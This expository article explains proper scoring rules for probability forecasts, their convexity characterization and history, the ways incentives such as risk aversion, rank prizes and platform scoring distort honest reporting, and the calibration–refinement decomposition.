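# Proper scoring rules and how they reward calibrated, honest probability reports

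## What a proper scoring rule is and why honest reports score best

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70%, the formula calculates a score from the 70% and whether it rained. The idea comes from meteorology. Economists adopted it to find out what people believe, and statisticians use it to fit models. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, also mention two public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, that grade their users this way.

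A fruit grower pays a forecaster to estimate the chance of frost tonight, and the forecaster says 70%. Whether or not there is frost, the outcome can't show that 70% was right or wrong, and the grower can't check whether the forecaster really believes it. The payment can therefore depend only on the stated probability and the outcome. A proper scoring rule is a payment schedule, announced beforehand, under which the forecaster expects to earn the most by stating the probability they really believe.

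Some notation makes this exact. Let p be the forecaster's belief, the probability they hold, and q the report, the probability they state. The rule S gives a reward S(q, 1) if the event happens and S(q, 0) if it does not. Higher is better, except where the word "loss" marks the opposite. Before the outcome is in, a forecaster who reports q can expect

p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0).

This is the expected score. Its weights are p and 1 − p regardless of the report, so someone who believes 70% but reports 90% still thinks there is a 30% chance of scoring S(0.9, 0).

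A rule is proper if, for every belief p, no report has a higher expected score than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Strict propriety is the useful condition because, as Border points out in *Convexity and incentive design*, even a flat fee is proper. A forecaster who gets the same ten dollars whatever happens does equally well by lying or telling the truth. Both definitions make the restrictive assumption that the forecaster cares only about the expected score.

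### The obvious rule fails

The first scoring rule most people would think of rewards exaggerated confidence, because it scores a report by the probability it gave to whatever happened. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of frost is 0.7. An honest report scores 0.7 if frost comes and 0.3 if it doesn't, so its expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A report of 1 has an expected score of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70, so the forecaster should claim to be certain to get the best expected score.

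The same problem arises for beliefs other than 0.7. The expected score under this linear rule is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which rearranges to (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q. This is a straight line in q, so unless p is one half, the score is highest at one end. The best report is 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it, so the grower gets only a yes or no and doesn't learn how confident the forecaster is. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the same failure for continuous quantities. A forecaster whose belief is a standard bell curve scores better under the linear rule by reporting a narrow block of probability around the peak.

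### Three rules that work

The Brier loss is (q − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The spherical score is the linear reward divided by the length of the vector of reported probabilities, which gives q / √(q² + (1 − q)²) if the event happens and (1 − q) / √(q² + (1 − q)²) if it doesn't.

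For a forecaster who believes 0.7, the expected scores come out as follows.

| Report | Linear score | Brier loss (lower is better) | Logarithmic score | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.21 | −0.611 | 0.762 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.25 | −0.765 | 0.729 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.700 |

The scores improve as the report moves away from the belief under the linear rule, but get worse under the other three. The minus infinity arises because a report of 1 gives probability 0 to the event not happening, which this forecaster thinks has a 30% chance, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

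A table of three reports proves nothing about the rest, but for the Brier rule a line of calculus does. The expected loss is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its derivative with respect to q is −2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q, which simplifies to 2(q − p). That is negative while q is below p, zero at q = p and positive beyond, so the loss has a single lowest point at the honest report. Multiplying out the expected loss gives the same answer in a more informative form:

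expected Brier loss = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term depends only on the belief, and no choice of report can change it. The second is the price of the misstatement.

The same method works for the logarithmic rule. The expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its derivative with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at the maximum, q = p. For the spherical rule, a geometric argument is quicker. Represent the belief by the vector (p, 1 − p) and the report by the vector (q, 1 − q). The rule divides by the report vector's length, so only its direction matters, and the expected score is the length of the belief vector times the cosine of the angle between the two. This is largest when the vectors point the same way, which means q = p because each vector's coordinates sum to 1.

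Published Brier scores can be compared only if they use the same version of the rule. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, summed the squared errors over all possible outcomes, including both "rain" and "no rain", so the worst possible score was 2. The version above counts one error per event, so its worst score is 1. For a yes/no event, the original score is exactly double, and the 0.21, 0.25 and 0.30 in the table would be 0.42, 0.50 and 0.60. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, treats the difference as a matter of tradition, since multiplying a rule by a positive constant or adding a constant to it never changes which report is best. But a score of 0.2 indicates a much better forecaster on Brier's original scale than on the one used above. The sign also varies between papers. Gneiting and Raftery write every rule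 as a reward, while most of the more recent literature, according to Waghmare and Ziegel, writes every rule as a loss.

### Straight lines under a curve

Calculus handles the scoring rules one at a time, but a single kind of graph works for all of them, for any yes/no event. The horizontal axis is the forecaster's belief p, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the expected score. For a fixed report, such as 0.9, the expected score is p · S(0.9, 1) + (1 − p) · S(0.9, 0). This is a straight line in p that runs from S(0.9, 0) at p = 0 to S(0.9, 1) at p = 1. Every possible report has a line like this. The forecaster's belief fixes p, and choosing a report means choosing one of these lines, whose height at p is the expected score.

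The upper edge of the bundle of lines is the best-score curve, G(p), which gives the highest expected score available to a forecaster with belief p. If the rule is proper, no line is higher at p than the line for the honest report, so G(p) is also the expected score of an honest report. The line for a report q therefore meets the curve at q and never rises above it. If the rule is strictly proper, the line meets the curve only at q.

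An upper edge of straight lines is always convex, meaning that it bends upwards and that a chord drawn between two of its points never passes below it. The proof is short:

1. Take two beliefs a and b, and a third belief m somewhere between them. The line for the honest report at m has height G(m) at m.
2. Because it is straight, that height is a weighted average of the line's heights at a and at b.
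3. Those two heights are at most G(a) and G(b), since no line rises above the upper edge.
4. So G(m) is at most the same weighted average of G(a) and G(b), which is the height of the chord at m.

If the rule is strictly proper, the heights in step 3 are below G(a) and G(b), so the curve is strictly convex, meaning it has no straight segments.

The argument also runs backwards, and this is the more surprising half. Draw any strictly convex curve G over the interval from 0 to 1. At each point q draw the tangent. Pay a forecaster who reports q the height of that tangent at the right edge if the event happens, and its height at the left edge if it doesn't. With G′(q) for the slope of the curve at q, the payments are

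S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q) G′(q)

S(q, 0) = G(q) − q G′(q).

The expected score of report q for someone with belief p is then the height, at p, of the line tangent to the curve at q. A tangent to a strictly convex curve lies below the curve everywhere except at the point of contact, so the forecaster gets the highest expected score only by reporting q = p. Where the curve has a corner, any line that touches the corner without crossing the curve can replace the tangent. The tangent may be vertical at the curve's two ends, which is why the logarithmic rule can give a score of minus infinity.

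Putting G(p) = −p(1 − p) into the formulas gives the negative Brier loss, which is −(1 − q)² if the event happens and −q² if it doesn't. Using p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) instead gives ln q and ln(1 − q), and using the length of the vector (p, 1 − p), √(p² + (1 − p)²), gives the spherical rule. Every strictly convex function gives its own strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many. For example, G(p) = p⁴ gives a score of 4q³ − 3q⁴ if the event happens and −3q⁴ if it doesn't. This rule treats "yes" and "no" quite differently, but it is still strictly proper. With a belief of 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of 0.240, compared with 0.163 for a report of 0.5 and 0.073 for a report of 0.9.

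The construction also shows what is wrong with the linear rule. Honest reporting under that rule earns p² + (1 − p)² on average, which is strictly convex, as the construction requires. But the linear rule's lines have only half the slope of the curve's tangents, so they cross the curve instead of touching it, and a forecaster can get above the curve by moving to another line. Replacing those lines with the tangents changes the payments to 1 − 2(1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − 2q² if it doesn't. These are the Brier penalties, doubled and subtracted from 1. A forecaster who believes 0.7 still expects to earn 0.58 by reporting it, but claiming certainty now earns an expected 0.40 instead of 0.70.

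A rule can be proper without being strictly proper when its best-score curve has straight stretches. Gneiting and Raftery give the zero-one score as an example. A forecaster scores 1 if the outcome they called more likely happens and 0 if it doesn't, while a report of exactly one half scores 0.5. The best-score curve is the larger of p and 1 − p, which forms a V made of two straight pieces. If the forecaster's belief is 0.7, every report above one half has an expected score of 0.7. No report has a higher expected score than the honest one, but the rule always gives reports of 0.7 and 0.99 the same score.

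The same proof works for more than two outcomes, except that the lines become planes and the curve becomes a bowl over the set of possible probability vectors.

### The cost of misreporting

The vertical gap at p between the curve and the line for report q is how much worse a forecaster who believes p expects to score by reporting q instead of p. For the Brier rule, this gap is (p − q)², as the expanded formula showed. In the table, for example, 0.25 exceeds 0.21 by 0.04, which is 0.2².

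For the logarithmic rule the gap is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Information theorists call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the report to the belief. It is the average, weighted by the believed probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's believed probability to its reported probability. It is zero when the belief and report agree and positive otherwise. For a belief of 0.7 and a report of 0.9, it is 0.154.

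The Kullback–Leibler divergence is asymmetric. A forecaster who believes 0.9 and reports 0.7 loses 0.116, while one who believes 0.7 and reports 0.9 loses 0.154. Under the Brier rule, both lose 0.04. In a landmark 1971 article, the statistician Leonard Savage showed that, for a yes/no event, the Brier rule is the only one, up to rescaling, whose loss stays the same when belief and report are swapped, because any such loss must be a multiple of the squared difference between them.

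A small misstatement worsens the expected score more where the curve bends more sharply. The Brier curve bends equally everywhere, but the logarithmic curve has a second derivative of 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a belief of 50% and about 101 at a belief of 1%. Under the logarithmic rule, a misstatement of the same small size therefore worsens the expected score far more near 0% or 100%.

A result that Mark Schervish published in 1989, and that Gneiting and Raftery restate, gives this bending a practical meaning. Suppose the fruit grower lights heaters whenever the reported chance of frost exceeds some threshold c. Heating on a mild night loses c and failing to heat on a frosty one loses 1 − c, so c is the right threshold for that grower. Growers with different costs have different thresholds. Adding up the losses that one report causes across all thresholds from 0 to 1, with equal weight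 on each, gives half the Brier loss. Weighting each threshold by 1/(c(1 − c)) instead gives the log loss, the negative of the logarithmic score. Apart from some technicalities at the ends of the scale, every proper rule is a sum of this kind with its own weights, which set how much the decisions of growers at each threshold count. The weight at each threshold is the bend of the curve there, and the rule is strictly proper when every stretch of thresholds, however short, has some weight.

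### From Brier to the general theorem

Weather forecasters used rough probabilities long before anyone knew how to grade them. According to Border, W. E. Cooke introduced the practice in Western Australia in 1905, and E. B. Garriott objected from the United States that the public wanted its forecasts "concisely and in unequivocal terms". In 1950, Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wrote that forecasters often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to analyse the weather, and that this tempted them into "hedging" or "playing the system". He intended his squared-error score to remove this temptation. With it, he wrote, a forecaster would soon learn that he was "fooling nobody but himself" if he put down only zeros and ones without the skill to back them up.

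It is debatable whether Brier proved this. Waghmare and Ziegel credit him with showing that the rule gives forecasters a reason to state their most accurate estimate, while Border finds his argument hard to follow. Brier explicitly states only that a forecaster who gives the same probabilities on every occasion gets the lowest loss by giving the frequencies with which the outcomes occur. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. On his doubled scale, a constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42, a constant forecast of 0.2 would have scored 0.44, and the forecasts actually made scored 0.19. This is the calculation given earlier for the Brier rule, with the frequency in place of the belief, so it takes only a small step to get from his result to the one about honest reports.

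I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule in 1952. In 1956, John McCarthy stated the general theorem, which links proper scoring rules to convex functions, but gave no proof. Arlo Hendrickson and Robert Buehler published a full proof in 1971. In the meantime, social scientists had developed the spherical rule. The word "proper" seems to date from a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy.

Savage's article appeared in December 1971, a month after his death. It worked out the mathematics of using proper rules to elicit people's personal probabilities, and its closing section discussed practical uses. Sono (2006), *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a Japanese commentary on that section, reproduces long passages of it in English. Savage was thinking primarily of experts, such as weather forecasters, doctors and geologists looking for oil, but he also thought the rules might help people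 with their own opinions. He reported that those who had experimented with the rules generally felt that frequent practice helps a person "to combat vagueness" and to reach their own probability faster and more accurately, though he admitted that this would be hard to test.

Savage described his own formula for proper rules as "figurative", and it left some cases unresolved, including curves with corners, scores of minus infinity, and forecasts of quantities that can take infinitely many values. Gneiting and Raftery resolved these cases in a 2005 technical report, the forerunner of their much-cited 2007 journal article. Their theorem covers probability forecasts on any sample space. Its one-paragraph proof uses the same argument as the picture of lines under a curve, with general probability distributions in place of the single number p.

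## When a proper rule fails to make honesty pay

Under a strictly proper rule, the honest report has the highest expected score. Four more assumptions are needed to conclude that a forecaster will actually report honestly:

1. The forecaster wants the highest expected score, so an extra point is worth the same to them at any level.
2. The report affects neither the outcome nor whether anyone observes it.
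3. The forecaster's reward depends on their own score and not on their rank.
4. The forecaster answers a fixed set of questions, and the outcomes don't change how much each question counts.

### Risk aversion

Suppose the fruit grower pays the forecaster 1 minus the Brier loss, in thousands of dollars. A forecaster who believes the chance of frost is 0.7 and reports it gets 0.91 if frost comes and 0.51 if it doesn't. Reporting 0.65 changes these payments to about 0.88 and 0.58. The expected payment falls by only 0.0025, while the gap between the two payments narrows from 0.40 to 0.30, a trade many people would take. For a forecaster who values money by its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before, the best report is about 0.65. A report of 0.5 pays 0.75 whether or not frost comes, so risk aversion pulls reports towards 0.5.

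In a passage that Sono quotes, Savage says that larger stakes make an expert think harder but also increase the distortion. He hoped that small or "purely symbolic" payments, on top of the expert's usual fee, would be enough. In the example, adding a fixed fee of 10 to the payment does reduce the distortion, and the same forecaster's best report is then 0.696. But Savage thought any serious cash incentive would fail for events with odds of one in a million.

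Another remedy is to correct the reports afterwards. In 2009 Theo Offerman and colleagues proposed asking people to report probabilities they already know, measuring how far their answers differ from the known values, and using those differences to adjust their other reports.

Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, instead use the score to set the forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize. The experimenter draws a random number, and the forecaster wins if their loss is smaller than that number. If the number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a Brier loss of 0.09 gives a 91% chance of winning. Since the forecaster either wins the prize or doesn't, how they value amounts in between no longer matters. Anyone who wants the prize should want the best chance of winning it, and an honest report gives them that.

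### Experiments with lottery payments

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people see it that way. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, and asked them to report that chance. The true answer was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. The experimenters told everyone that an accurate report would maximise their chance of winning the $8 prize, but varied how much else each group of about 60 students learned about the payment.

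| What the students learned about the payment | False reports, all questions | False reports, true chance not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A verbal description of the method, no numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy maximises the chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Seeing the incentives made the students less truthful. In the group that saw all the numbers, false reports tended to fall between the true chance and 50%. Another group started with no numbers but saw its chances of winning after each round. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

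The low cost of a small lie explains the misreporting better than risk aversion does. The lottery should remove the effect of risk aversion, and the students' attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported. A student who knows the chance is 80% but reports 70% lowers their overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, a loss worth eight cents. But their chance of winning if the urn turns out to be blue rises from 36% to 51%, and some students evidently wanted that protection. When Danz and colleagues offered 162 people the same pairs of lotteries without asking for a probability, most didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning.

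The bias can change a study's conclusions. The same researchers repeated an earlier experiment on gender and competition, using the lottery payment to measure confidence. When participants weren't given the numbers, men rated their own chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women rated theirs, after adjusting for performance. When participants were given them, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

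Later work disagrees about how general the problem is. Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. Healy and Kagel ran new experiments with teams and could read their chat. They found very little misreporting on easy questions and little sign of manipulation. When they replicated the original design, the results depended on the screen layout. Most people told the truth even under a payment rule that did not make honesty the best strategy. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered another repeat of the original experiment to look for other explanations of the bias. It ran in October 2025.

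The lottery has also done badly online. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that it took people longer and produced larger errors than simply asking them without paying for accuracy. But in a randomised trial by Rholes and Wabitsch (2024), paying for accuracy reduced the upward bias in people's inflation expectations by 3.4 percentage points. It makes sense that money helps more with forecasting inflation, which takes research, than with reporting a known chance, which doesn't. For a known chance, the safest course seems to be to use a proper rule, tell people truthfully that honesty is their best policy, and keep the payoff table out of sight.

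### When the report decides the outcome

A proper rule can fail when the report affects whether anyone observes the outcome. Savage's example is a geologist whom an oil company asks about a possible well. If the company is going to drill anyway, any proper rule will work. If it drills only when the geologist is optimistic, a pessimistic report can't be scored because nobody finds out whether there was oil. Savage thought this difficulty was everywhere. Nobody learns what would have happened if a surgeon had operated on a patient who didn't have surgery, or if a college had admitted a student it turned away.

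A flat fee for undrilled wells doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the company drills if the geologist reports at least 0.3. It pays 1 minus the Brier loss for a drilled well and 0.9 for an undrilled one. A geologist who believes 0.4 expects 0.76 from an honest report, but would get 0.9 for certain by reporting 0.2.

Savage's answer was to give the geologist a share in the business. Suppose the well costs $3 million and oil would bring in $10 million, so drilling is worthwhile when the chance of oil exceeds 30%. With a 1% share, a geologist who puts the chance at 40% expects to gain $10,000 if the company drills, and one who puts it at 20% expects to lose $10,000. Both want the company to act on their honest probability. An undrilled well pays the geologist nothing whether or not it held oil, so the payment can be settled without finding out.

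The profit share is a proper rule but not a strictly proper one. A geologist who believes 0.4 loses nothing by reporting 0.9, because the company drills either way. Savage noted this weakness, which shrinks if the company has finer choices to make, such as how much to spend on the well. He also warned that the geologist must be confident that the managers will adopt the reported probabilities as their own, and that an expert who wants a promotion may care more about looking competent than about the profits.

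A report can also change the event it forecasts. Suppose a respected analyst thinks a bank has a 30% chance of failing. If she announces that it will certainly fail, the announcement will start a run, the bank will fail, and she will get a perfect score. Choosing a different proper rule doesn't remove this incentive, because every proper rule gives its best score to a 100% forecast that comes true.

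### Prizes for rank

Forecasters are rarely paid by proper score outside laboratories. Most real forecasting settings are competitions that rank people by their scores, as Witkowski and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. A prize for first place changes which report is best for the forecaster, even when the underlying rule is strictly proper.

In a contest where the best score on a single question wins a prize, suppose a contestant believes the event has probability 0.6 and the only rival reports 0.6. An honest report ties, for an expected half of the prize. A report of 0.61 beats the rival whenever the event happens, so it wins the whole prize with probability 0.6. A report of 1 has the same chance of winning, so the organiser can't infer the contestant's belief from the report. With several questions, the best strategy also depends on the standings.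 A contestant who leads before the last question can guarantee a win by copying the nearest rival's report.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, used simulations to estimate how much a contestant could gain by misreporting. In a tournament with five questions and 30 rivals, one contestant knew the true probabilities. This contestant finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly and 17.3% of the time when misstating two of the five forecasts. The gain from distorting any single forecast was much smaller once a tournament had about ten questions.

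They suggest awarding the prize by lottery, with better scores earning more tickets. The details matter, because a contestant's chance of winning has to rise in a straight line with their own score. One design that works for n contestants, with scores between 0 and 1, gives each of them a chance of

1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n.

These chances always add up to 1, and no contestant can change the others' scores, so reporting honestly is again the best strategy. But even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2/n chance of winning, which is 1 in 150 with 300 contestants. BenRoesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, which built the software for Good Judgment Open, wrote that the company had tried lottery prizes and found them somewhat helpful.

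Even if everyone reports honestly, the winner of a forecasting tournament may not be among the best forecasters. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions. The most accurate contestant always reported the true probability, and the least accurate was off by about 30 percentage points. In head-to-head comparisons, a contestant with a typical error of 10 points beat one with an error of 15 points 78% of the time. But the overall winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

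This happens because the best forecasters all give nearly the same answers and get nearly the same score, while the scores of less accurate forecasters are spread out. Suppose every true probability is 0.5. A perfect forecaster's total Brier loss over 100 questions is then exactly 25. Someone who reports 0.4 or 0.6 at random has an expected loss of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and therefore has roughly a 15% chance of doing better than the perfect forecaster. Among hundreds of such people, some will be lucky enough to do so.

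It is less clear how far this applies to real tournaments. When Aldous assumed that even the best contestants made errors of 15 points, better forecasters did win more often, though still less reliably than one might expect. His model also assumes that contestants' errors are independent. Real contestants read the same news and probably err in the same direction, so a lucky outlier is less likely. He cites evidence that the "superforecasters", whom the Good Judgment Project selected for their results in a US government tournament, stayed accurate over hundreds of later questions. First place in one tournament is weak evidence of skill, much weaker than good results year after year.

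### Choosing questions and comparing scores

An honest forecaster who knows the true probability p still expects a Brier loss of p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for an even chance and 0.09 for a 10% chance, so a low average loss can come from choosing easy questions. Sempere and Lawsen work out when skipping a question improves a forecaster's average. A forecaster with an average loss of 0.16, which is 0.2 × 0.8, can expect a better average by skipping every question with a probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. If their average is 0.04, any report in that range makes it worse whatever the outcome. An organiser can prevent this by requiring forecasters to answer every question, or by using the crowd's forecast for any they skip.

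The usual response is to score people relative to a benchmark, and here it matters whether the organiser subtracts or divides. Subtracting the benchmark's loss is harmless on any given question, because the forecaster can't change it. Meteorologists often divide instead. Their skill score is

1 − (forecaster's loss)/(loss of a reference forecast),

and it is generally improper. Suppose the reference forecast for a single event is 0.3, which has a loss of 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Division makes the forecaster's error count more than five times as much when the event doesn't happen. Someone who believes 0.5 gets the best expected skill score by reporting about 0.16. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the problem fades as the number of forecasts grows. With 100 similar questions, one outcome barely changes the reference's total loss, and the best report for the same belief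 is about 0.495.

Good Judgment Open used a relative Brier score, which subtracts the crowd's score from the forecaster's. BenRoesch defended it in reply to an early version of Sempere and Lawsen's criticism. He argued that people gain points where they can improve on the crowd, which is what the organisers want, and that copying the crowd is pointless because leaving a question blank also scores zero. He admitted that the incentives weren't perfect, but said that getting people to forecast at all was a much bigger problem.

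Whether he is right depends on how the platform calculates and combines relative scores. If it averages them, a good forecaster should still avoid questions on which the crowd is nearly right. Someone who is certain that an event won't happen, when the crowd says 5%, gains only 0.0025, which would lower a good forecaster's average, typically 0.05 or more. Adding up the scores removes this problem, since every gain then raises the total. Whether copying the crowd helps depends on the benchmark. If the benchmark is the loss of the crowd's combined forecast, copying that forecast gains nothing. If it is the average of the individual losses, copying always produces a gain when people disagree. With half the crowd at 0.2 and half at 0.6, a report of 0.4 beats the average loss by 0.04 whether or not the event happens.

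Relative scoring also gives people a reason to withhold what they know. A top-ten Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. BenRoesch agreed that forecasters had little reason to explain their forecasts, but pointed out that everyone could still see their probabilities.

The most serious flaw that Sempere and Lawsen found was in how Good Judgment Open handled time. In 2021 the site averaged each forecaster's daily Brier losses over the days a question was open. Consider a question with a 10% chance of resolving "yes" after two weeks, and otherwise certain to resolve "no" after a year. If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score, but if it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. The expected loss from reporting q during those two weeks is therefore

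0.1 × (1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q²,

which is lowest at q = 0.74. A forecaster who believed 10% did best by reporting 74%. The remedy is to divide by the planned length of the question instead of its actual length, so that two weeks always count as two weeks. Metaculus already did this, although it confused new users, who wondered why they earned so few points on questions that resolved early.

The flaw mattered because Good Judgment recruited new superforecasters from the top 2% of the site's users. When Sempere and Lawsen contacted the company, it said it had known about the problem since the original government tournament, when it had raised the matter with the organisers but the other participants had voted to keep the rule. Its superforecasters worked on a separate platform that did use a proper rule.

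## How a score splits into calibration and refinement

Under any strictly proper rule, a forecaster's average score over many days splits exactly into a calibration term and a refinement term. The calibration term rewards probabilities that match how often it rains, so it should rain on 70% of the days given a 70% chance. The refinement term rewards telling the days when rain is likely from the days when it isn't.

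We can define calibration exactly by grouping days with the same report, such as all the days with a report of 0.7. For each report q, let ν(q) be that group's share of all days and ρ(q) the frequency of rain within it. The forecaster is calibrated if ρ(q) = q for every report they use. This definition only makes sense if reports repeat. If a forecaster uses each number only once, every ρ(q) is 0 or 1 and can't be used to judge calibration. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) therefore restricts forecasters to a fixed list of reports, which matters little in practice because many weather forecasters already round to one decimal place.

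A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without any skill. If it rains on half of all days, someone who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call such a forecaster "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows how often it rains.

Savage described the opposite case in a passage that Sono quotes. An expert who always gives a tiny probability to what actually happens, and to nothing else, would be "as useful as one who is omniscient", because a client who noticed the pattern could reverse every forecast. Savage called this expert a "perfect fool", whose opinions nobody should adopt as they stand. The reports contain all the information a client could want, but the stated probabilities are wrong.

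### The theorem and its proof

DeGroot and Fienberg proved that the split works for every strictly proper rule. Meteorologists had already found it for the Brier rule. The proof takes a few lines:

1. On the days with report q, it rained a fraction ρ of the time, so the average score on those days is ρ · S(q, 1) + (1 − ρ) · S(q, 0).
2. This is also the expected score of someone who believes ρ and reports q. Had they reported ρ, they would have expected G(ρ), the height of the best-score curve.
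3. Add and subtract G(ρ), then average over the groups, weighting each by its share of the days:

total score = Σ ν(q) [ρ(q) S(q, 1) + (1 − ρ(q)) S(q, 0) − G(ρ(q))] + Σ ν(q) G(ρ(q)).

The first sum is the calibration term. Strict propriety makes each bracket negative unless q = ρ(q), so the term reaches its maximum of zero only if the forecaster is calibrated. The second sum is the refinement term. It depends on how the forecaster grouped the days, but not on the probability reported for each group. Because G is convex, this term is higher when the groups' frequencies are further apart.

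*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes the groups as bins and the reports as their labels. Calibration means labeling the bins correctly, and refinement means filling each bin with similar days. For the Brier loss, the calibration part is the average of (q − ρ(q))² and the refinement part is the average of ρ(q)(1 − ρ(q)), and lower values are better for both.

Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. Forecaster A says 0.5 every day. Forecaster B says 0.9 on 50 days, of which 40 are rainy, and 0.1 on the other 50, of which 10 are rainy. Forecaster C says 0.01 on every rainy day and 0.99 on every dry day.

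| Forecaster | Calibration loss | Refinement loss | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Perfect fool | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |

B is overconfident, since it rains on only 80% of the days when B forecasts a 90% chance. B still scores much better than A, which is perfectly calibrated. B also has the lower log loss, at 0.545 compared with 0.693 for A.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier loss into three parts:

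Brier loss = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is another name for the calibration loss. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall frequency of rain, and resolution is the average squared distance between the groups' frequencies and b. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17 for B and 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 for A. The refinement loss is uncertainty minus resolution. Separating these two terms is useful because uncertainty depends only on the weather. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, a forecaster who always says 2% gets a loss of only 0.0196 with zero resolution.

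Anyone who knows B's record can improve on B by saying 0.8 whenever B says 0.9, and 0.2 whenever B says 0.1. This removes the calibration loss and leaves the refinement loss at 0.16. DeGroot and Fienberg show that correcting forecasts in this way improves the score of any miscalibrated forecaster under any strictly proper rule. Savage warned that an expert who suspects a client of adjusting the forecasts may start adjusting them in advance, and that the client may then adjust for that, so the adjustments escalate.

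### Comparing calibrated forecasters

Among calibrated forecasters, only refinement matters, and sometimes one forecaster is better than another for every purpose. DeGroot and Fienberg call one calibrated forecaster more refined than another if adding noise to the first forecaster's reports can make them behave like the second's.

Let D be the corrected version of B, so that D says 0.8 on half the days and 0.2 on the other half. If we switch each of D's reports to the other value with probability one quarter, it rains on 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of the days in the high group and on 35% of those in the low group. A forecaster who says 0.65 for the high group and 0.35 for the low group is therefore calibrated but less refined than D. If the switching probability is one half, it rains equally often in both groups, and the calibrated forecast is the same as A's. The least refined calibrated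 forecaster always reports the base rate, and the most refined one says only 0 or 1 and is always right.

In general, let h(y | x) be the probability that the noise turns a report of x into a report of y. The forecaster with shares ν₁ is at least as refined as the one with shares ν₂ if some h satisfies, for every y,

Σ h(y | x) ν₁(x) = ν₂(y)

Σ h(y | x) x ν₁(x) = y ν₂(y),

where the sums run over x. The first condition gives the new reports the right shares, and the second keeps them calibrated.

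DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, points out that anyone choosing between two such experts should prefer the more refined one, whatever decision they have to make. This standard is so demanding that many pairs of experts can't be ranked at all. Suppose C and D are both calibrated, and C says 0 on 17% of days, 1 on another 17% and 0.5 on the remaining 66%.

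| Forecaster | Brier loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.165 | 0.457 |
| D | 0.160 | 0.500 |

D scores better under the Brier rule, and C scores better under the logarithmic rule. Neither is more refined than the other. Adding noise to D's reports can't produce C's, because it can't create a group of days on which rain is certain. Adding noise to C's reports can't produce D's either. The rainiest half of the days that can be picked out using C's reports consists of the 17% with certain rain and 33% with an even chance, and it rains on only 67% of those.

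The disagreement matters to people who use the forecasts. Suppose C and D forecast frost instead of rain for the fruit growers described earlier, who lose c by heating on a mild night and 1 − c by not heating on a frosty one. A grower with c = 0.5 loses an average of 0.165 per night by following C and 0.10 by following D. A grower with c = 0.9, who should heat only when frost is almost certain, loses an average of 0.033 by following C and 0.05 by following D.

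Ranking experts individually can also hide how informative their forecasts are together. DeGroot gives an example of two calibrated experts who always put the chance of rain at either 1/4 or 3/4. Over a typical 16 days, both say 1/4 on one day, both say 3/4 on nine, and they disagree on six. It rains exactly when they agree. Each expert's forecasts are rather vague alone, but a client who hears both can forecast perfectly.

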